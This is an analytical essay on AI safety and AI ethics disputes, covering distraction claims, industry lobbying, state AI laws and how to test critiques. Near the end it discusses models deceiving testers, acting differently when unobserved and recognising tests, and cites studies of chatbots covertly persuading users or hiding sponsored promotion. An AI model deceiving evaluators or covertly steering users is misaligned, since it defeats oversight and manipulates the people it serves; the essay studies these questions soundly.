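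Campaigners have found that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand protection against catastrophic risks. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested which messages might mobilise people, using a sample of 1,063. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children performed best, so the team recommends campaigning on everyday harms. If safety advocates take this advice, they will talk more about present harms because they fear extinction.

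If the distraction hypothesis is right after all, public concern about bias and job losses should fall after each new wave of extinction coverage, and fall most among people who followed the coverage closely. To test this directly in a longer experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to receive weekly news about either extinction risk or other AI topics for six months, then give each participant $10 to divide among charities that work on different problems. The hypothesis predicts that the extinction-risk group would give less to charities working on present harms.

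### Where money and political attention went

Evidence on money and politics is thinner. In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance posted an analysis to an online forum that looked for signs that the extinction warnings issued that spring had distracted from present harms. The author admitted to being closer to the safety side than to its critics.

Grants to the critics' organisations had grown. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

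The author also compared Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several well-known critics, before and after the warnings. Searches rose for 11 of them. The author then used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general interest in AI. The effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero for ten topics, positive for two and negative for two, most clearly for copyright. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the author acknowledged is unlikely.

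The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes that year. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international and national bodies could handle present harms better. Critics can reasonably say that extinction risk took time away from present harms, at least at this one meeting.

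The evidence doesn't show how much support work on present harms would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so this work could have grown and still received less than it otherwise would have. If annual funding rose from $50 million to $100 million but would otherwise have reached $150 million, the critics would still be right. The grants also cover only a few organisations, and most came within months of the warnings, when foundations had hardly had time to change their plans.

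Later events give the distraction claim little support. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought that neither public opinion nor the work of campaign coalitions had supported it, and that safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide key races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Three years of extinction warnings had evidently not stopped voters from caring about a present harm, though a nearby data centre is easier to notice than a biased algorithm.

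If the warnings displace other work, a foundation that starts a programme on catastrophic risk should cut its grants for work on present harms relative to similar foundations that do not start one. Legislative committees that hold hearings on catastrophic risk should spend fewer hours on bias, privacy and working conditions than comparable committees that do not. Growth in both kinds of work would suggest that concern about one AI risk encourages concern about others.

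### Influence and capture

The claim that companies benefit is harder to test, because companies can try to influence a law without succeeding. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes lobbying that leads to a good law, as well as failed lobbying for a bad one.

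In early 2024, the team held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society to ask which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
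| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Some of the agenda-setting involved safety. One expert said that voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards as its models become more capable, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. But companies also told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, or that they had to choose between safety and innovation. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The interviewees disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation, so two of them could agree on what a company had done and still disagree about whether it was capture.

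Critics make two nearly opposite predictions about what companies want. Some predict that large developers will favour strict rules because these keep out smaller competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.5% of a company's revenue at $1 billion a year and half at $10 million. Vipra and Korinek note that the heads of Google and OpenAI both asked for more regulation in 2023, and that some analysts suspected Google of wanting a repeat of the EU's data protection law, which large companies could afford more easily. Other critics predict that developers will use safety language to get weak rules or none.

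Most of Wei's interviewees worried about weak rules. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

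### Safety tests as an alternative to law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work could help companies avoid binding rules. Lawmakers have less reason to impose a safety policy on a company that already has its own. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire runs out of fuel.

Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they also call the science of testing "nascent", or new, when lawmakers propose binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in 2024 in response to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and wrote that the newness of the science was "a reason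 not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word a year earlier when it asked the government to help improve the tests. More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which strengthens the case for keeping it voluntary.

These quotations show that companies used the argument, but not that it changed a law or that it was insincere. A test may be reliable enough to prompt extra precautions but not to justify a fine. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods fail. Some of their other evidence has little to do with safety talk. For example, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law includes an exemption.

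A company that sincerely objects to binding tests because they are unreliable should already accept duties that do not depend on them, such as reporting accidents, and should drop its objection once the tests become reliable. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would find a new objection.

### What companies say when they oppose rules

If extinction talk were companies' main tool for influencing policy, reports of those efforts should mention it often. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters stories from the periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Using a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do, the study found 249 instances. It also recorded the arguments that accompanied these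 efforts.

The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to competitiveness in 12%. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about extinction, although one of the periods included the British summit, where the subject was prominent. The AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry, similarly says that the attack on regulation portrays rules as "anti-innovation, superfluous bureaucracy, and unnecessary friction".

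The study is better evidence about companies' arguments than about how much capture occurs. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories.

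Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers repeat that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Applying the same list to news about banks or drug companies would help show whether the AI industry is unusual.

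American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and companies could use this process to overwhelm them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against capture through technical comments, but the study does not cover private meetings, where Wei's interviewees thought much of the influence occurred.

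### Lobbying money and lost elections

Lobbying records show how much companies spend to influence policy. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, a record for each company. Meta spent $5.9 million in the following quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

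The two companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement spent much less than Meta. Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, warned in 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out immediate challenges, so lobbying does not depend on fear of extinction. The records also show more about which subjects companies lobby on than about what they want. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but a company can lobby on safety standards to make them stricter or weaker.

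Election spending was far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), some of these groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

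*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost. By Wei's definition, a failed attempt at capture does not count as capture. But lost races do not show that the money had no effect, because a lawmaker may drop a bill to avoid becoming the groups' next target.

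### Three state laws

State laws are the best evidence so far on whether safety talk prevents regulation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers and deal mainly with catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

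These laws contradict the simple claim that warnings about catastrophe only help companies escape regulation. They are also evidence against the idea that developers want rules to keep out small competitors. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so established companies bear the costs.

A more careful version of the critique, that the laws may change little in practice, is still plausible. Leading developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, and one of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staff member, had suggested that large companies might want the law to copy what they already do. For a company just above New York's threshold, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Researchers could test this version by listing what each company did before a law took effect and counting how many of the law's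 duties were new. They could also compare successive drafts of a law with the changes that companies and civil society groups requested, to see whose requests lawmakers accepted more often.

The Illinois audits will be a harder test, because an independent auditor can contradict a company's own account of its safety. If developers use safety language to avoid control, they are likely to praise published frameworks while lobbying to weaken the audits before 2028 or to replace state laws with a milder federal one. If they use it to keep out competitors, they are likely to ask states to extend the same duties to smaller companies. If a developer supported strict audits and then published an unfavourable result, that would be evidence against both explanations.

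## How safety researchers can separate testable claims from framing

A critique of AI usually mixes claims that evidence could refute with claims that it could not. AI safety researchers who accept or reject the whole mixture will either waste effort on framing or overlook a real hazard. Five questions help to take it apart:

1. Which sentences describe, explain, predict or judge?
2. What observation would count against each of them?
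3. What is the baseline?
4. Who fixed the measure, and when?
5. What decision would the answer change?

Suppose a critic writes that a city's police software sends most patrols to poor districts, that it does so because it learned from arrest records, that the imbalance will grow, and that the city should scrap the software. Patrol logs could refute her description, and logs from before the city bought the software could serve as a baseline. To test her explanation, the city could retrain the software on residents' reports and see whether patrols spread out. Her prediction fails if the imbalance stays the same over several rounds of retraining on new arrest records. No observation can refute her judgement directly, but it loses support if her factual claims are wrong.

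It matters when researchers choose a measure, because people who look long enough can usually find a result they like. If a researcher tries 20 independent measures after seeing the data and there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Researchers can prevent this by preregistering a study, which means publishing the measures and the analysis before they collect data. But a vendor can preregister a measure that doesn't capture the critics' concern, so it also helps to ask whether the critics accept the definition behind it. Wallach's framework lets them debate that definition separately from the instrument.

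If the city would keep using the software regardless of what was in the patrol logs, the dispute is about politics or values, and a better test will not resolve it.

### Five claims in "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They called a language model a stochastic parrot because, in their view, it joins word sequences from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning. The paper makes at least five separate claims, though people tend to defend or attack it as a whole.

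| Claim | What would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models cost more energy and money | Better models that need less of both to develop | The best-known figure was far too high, but leading models' costs rose |
| Larger web datasets are not more diverse | Views in the data matching the population's more closely as datasets grow | Partial support, from evidence on hateful content |
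| Very large datasets are too big to document afterwards | Useful audits of such datasets | Researchers have audited several public ones |
| Models do not understand language | Success on tests without misleading cues | Abilities improved greatly, and the dispute moved to definitions |
| High costs centralise power | Many new developers | Many entered, while ownership of computing power became more concentrated |

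The paper repeated the emissions estimate behind Strubell's "five cars", which was far too high. Its general claim about environmental impact did not depend on that number, and developers' own later figures support it. The paper also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. This question combines a factual claim about which languages developers served, which could change, with a judgement about fairness that emissions data cannot settle.

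The evidence on diversity was mostly about who writes online. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and developers had used links from Reddit to select training text for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views were more common in the training data than in the general population, but they did not measure how common those views were in either. Researchers could test the claim by classifying opinions in a random sample of training text and comparing them with a population survey. Birhane's later comparison of two image collections found a higher rate of hateful content in the larger one, which fits the claim, but the comparison had no population baseline.

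One of the paper's more specific predictions looks wrong. The prediction was that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. But none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. A new release may reuse much of an older model, so this does not show that developers retrain everything from scratch.

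"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses "documentation debt" for the risk that a dataset will be too large to document once it has been collected. Longpre's team nevertheless audited consent in three large text collections, one of them five years old, by studying the largest sites and a random sample of others. Sampling works well for common features but often misses rare ones. If one page in a million contains someone's medical records, a random sample of 10,000 pages has only a 1% chance of including one. For most commercial models, the bigger obstacle to an audit is that companies keep the data secret.

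The paper expresses its claim about power as "barriers to entry" and "power imbalances". Researchers can look for barriers to entry by counting entrants, and the OECD has found many new developers of language models. The paper gives no measure of "power imbalances", so its defenders and opponents can each choose a measure that suits them.

### Did its predictions about understanding fail?

Some critics say that the paper's predictions about understanding were falsifiable and that nearly all of them quickly failed. Most of their examples come from an earlier paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which the 2021 paper relies on. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that listens to messages between two people stranded on different islands and learns to imitate them. They expected the octopus to fail when one of the islanders asked for help building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear,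 because it had never connected words with things. They also doubted that a model trained only on text could complete "three plus five equals".

Models now answer all these questions. Other readers reply that only the prediction about arithmetic clearly failed. The octopus had heard a narrow range of conversations, they argue, whereas real models were trained on text about catapults, bears and nearly everything else. If so, the models' answers don't refute the prediction about the octopus, but that prediction is also irrelevant to the models people use.

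Bender replied to such arguments in May 2026 that "stochastic parrot" was a description of how language models function, not an empirical hypothesis, and that people had often misapplied it. If so, the phrase is framing, which means that benchmarks cannot refute it and researchers cannot use it to predict what a model will be unable to do.

Her reply does not cover everything in the 2021 paper, which states that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and cites experiments as proof. In those experiments, researchers removed accidental clues to the answers from test questions and showed that models had been relying on them. Whether the models of the time relied on such clues was testable. The paper also said that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. A defender could say that everything models have since learned to do fits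 this description, but if the defender would say so about any task, the claim no longer predicts anything.

Few decisions depend on whether a model understands language. A hospital considering a model to summarise patients' records needs to know how often it leaves out an allergy, compared with a doctor who has the same amount of time. If the model makes fewer serious errors, the hospital has a reason to use it, whether or not it understands the records.

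### Surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, set out her theory of surveillance capitalism in a 2019 book. In her account, companies collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. She argues that companies then start to steer people's behaviour, because influencing it is the surest way to predict it.

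Companies' privacy policies and advertising sales largely confirm the descriptive claim about data collection. The claim about control is causal, so testing it requires a comparison with similar people whom nobody tried to steer. Writers often support the causal claim with evidence of data collection, but a company can predict a purchase without causing it. Suppose a company shows an advertisement for running shoes to people who already have a 10% chance of buying a pair, and 11% of them buy. The company may credit the advertisement with 11 sales per 100 viewers, although it caused only one.

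In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a form of control that Zuboff's readers might find extreme. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

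This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change its users' political views in secret, at least on one policy over two months. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, while people in an open conversation had to listen to the case against their view. Velez and colleagues point out that a real chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation, so they think survey experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy.

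The result is less informative about advertising. Advertisers do not have to wait for a topic to come up, and they often want to influence a choice between two brands rather than change a political conviction. They can also profit from very small effects. A shift of one percentage point among a million customers is 10,000 people, which may be worth paying for even though nobody would call it control.

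The evidence on political advertising is more direct. Allcott, Guess, Kim and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, who were already unlikely to switch sides.

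An effect too small for the experiment to detect could still be a bargain for a campaign, so the experiment does not show that the advertisements were a waste of money. A Cato Institute research brief on an earlier version of the study reports that $1,000 of extra spending gained a party at most 30 net votes. At that upper limit, each vote would cost $33. Earlier research estimated that television advertising gained about 6 votes per $1,000, or $167 per vote.

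Chatbots may influence what people buy much more than search engines do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose a book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who were not influenced would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Of the people using the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books.

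Most participants failed to notice the promotion, and labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce its effect. When the team told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of participants detected them. These results support Zuboff's claim about steering, but only in one narrow setting. The participants were choosing a book to receive, and many probably had no favourite, so the effect might be much smaller for a car or a mortgage.

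The question matters commercially because, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The paper also reports that users can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short prompt, though they would first have to suspect that someone was steering them. An advertising company could test the broader theory by giving a random group of users an ad-free version for a year and comparing what they bought, and from whom, with other users' purchases.

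### The same questions for safety researchers

Safety researchers also make claims that are hard to test. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The first part is a prediction, but the second fits almost any future because it doesn't specify an outcome.

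In conversation, the prediction has largely come true. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose the issue and researched it in advance. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Its main advantage was supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI restricted to human writing speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

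In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for the same persuasive power outside experiments and found hardly any. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations and found that none had gained a real audience.

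The election result is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a video made with AI can be as easy to ignore as any other. The reply rate from one campaign that used chatbots to text voters is more informative. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Even if the voters who replied had shifted by the full 21 points that Velez's team measured, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been about a third of a point (1.7% × 21).

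"Stochastic Parrots" similarly warns that extremists could use language models to fill message boards with fake supporters and so recruit real ones. Critics and safety researchers could both test this by comparing how many real people join or reply on message boards with and without fake accounts.

Some safety researchers are cautious about the evidence too. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current AI is, and thinks its advantage in experiments probably does not carry over outside the lab. The article defines persuasion very broadly, to include relationship-building, attention, deception and even the discovery of new religions. This breadth is useful for thinking about what could go wrong, but anyone who warns of AI persuasion in this sense can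 always reply to a failed test by pointing to a form that nobody tested.

### Are arguments about AI doom unfalsifiable?

Critics often say that no evidence could count against the argument that AI will cause human extinction, because its proponents can treat a model's misbehavior in a test as evidence of danger and its good behavior as possible deception.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's position as the claim that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. This claim is falsifiable, because someone could build such a system and people could survive, but waiting for that result would be a dangerous way to test it. The critics' complaint makes more sense as a demand for predictions that people can check earlier.

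Forecasts of extinction are not useful tests by themselves. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 1%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so ten years of survival would favour the second person's forecast by a factor of only 1.1. They would learn almost nothing about who had judged the danger better.

Safety researchers can test some steps in the argument for extinction risk on existing models. They can check whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching, and whether further training removes such behaviour or only hides it. If unintended goals became rarer as models became more capable, and did not return when monitoring stopped, the argument would be weaker, and researchers should say in advance by how much.

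The suspicion that a model is deceiving its testers can also be reasonable. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and an honest model would pass her safety test 95% of the time. If a deceptive model could not recognise the test, it might pass only 30% of the time. A pass should then reduce her 20% to about 7%:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.07

But if a deceptive model always recognised the test and also passed 95% of the time, either a pass or a failure would leave her estimate at 20%, because both kinds of model would pass at the same rate. So someone who dismisses every pass as deception cannot treat a failure as proof of danger.

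Passing a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Researchers can measure this ability separately, for example by asking the model to sort conversation records into tests and real use. Assuming that the model is deceptive only protects a researcher's theory if she never checks the assumption. With this measurement, the assumption has consequences that other people can check, as did the assumption that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus.

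### What measurement leaves out

Some critics think that safety researchers already pay too much attention to what they can measure. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion. They accept that developers can and should test a model's accuracy, bias and robustness. But an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts and the people interact in ways that no test of a single part covers.

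Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The tanker's record was genuine, but it was not evidence about the airliner, where the subsystem worked differently. Boeing also did not tell pilots about important differences. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year.

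Another example shows how framing can lead researchers to a testable hypothesis. A health-care program in the United States used patients' medical costs as a measure of illness when selecting them for extra care. Because of unequal conditions in American society, Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Suppose two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year. If everyone above $8,000 gets extra care, a program that predicts both costs perfectly will still exclude the second patient.

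Testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Someone first had to suspect that medical spending reflects inequality as well as illness, which is the kind of suspicion that structural critics encourage. That framing gave researchers a reason to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Equal health would have counted against the suspicion, but the comparison showed that the problem was real.

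Kroll and colleagues' own argument needs the same treatment. They list features that organisations had before disasters, including constant rush, poor communication and a reluctance to hear bad news, and report that these are common in the technology industry. But a list of disasters doesn't show how common these features are in similar organisations that had no disaster. If 80% of both groups were in a constant rush, rushing would not help predict disasters. A developer could find out more by recording these features in many teams now and counting each team's serious incidents over the following years.

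They also reject questions about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, partly because these draw attention away from risks in real systems. That is a judgment about what deserves study, and their lessons do not depend on it, since a company that ignores warnings about a biased program might also ignore warnings about a dangerous one.

Measurement can also leave out people's reasons for objecting. A woman who does not want a company to use photographs of her children may feel no better after learning that the photographs made up a billionth of the training data and had no measurable effect on the model, because her complaint is that nobody asked her. A safety researcher who measured only the effect on the model would be testing a different complaint.

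### Why the two fields rarely work together

Safety researchers and critics of present harms have few opportunities to work together to separate testable claims from framing. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers by keywords and found that only 9.5% used terms from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

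By a rough calculation from their figures, about 51% would have done so if authors had chosen partners regardless of field. That gap is large, but some of the paper's other results are closer to their baselines. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller treat as a sign that the connection is fragile. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network. A better measure of separation is the share of pairs from different fields linked by a chain of at most five collaborations, which was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

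Researchers can also read each other's work without writing together, and the study did not measure how much they do. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, so many researchers may know more about the other field than their choice of co-authors suggests.

Roytburg and Miller think two disagreements keep the fields apart. Critics accuse safety researchers of distracting from present harms, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in public opinion. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to implement. The five questions can help with this vagueness, because a critic who names a measure and a baseline gives an engineer something to work on.

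Differences in training add to the problem. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Most agreed that studying people provides valuable evidence of harm, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to work with other disciplines less often. Respondents also lacked time, money and access to participants. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers who avoid such events may be even less willing to collaborate.

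The structural explanation for the lack of joint work is that a doctoral student in machine learning can run a benchmark in a few days, while a study of people may take months and need ethical approval, and reviewers may not value it more. If this is right, paying for participants and research staff should lead to more joint work. A foundation could test this by choosing at random among equally good applications from mixed teams, then comparing how many funded and unfunded teams carried out their studies. If the unfunded teams were just as likely to do so, a shortage of money would not explain why the fields don't work together more.
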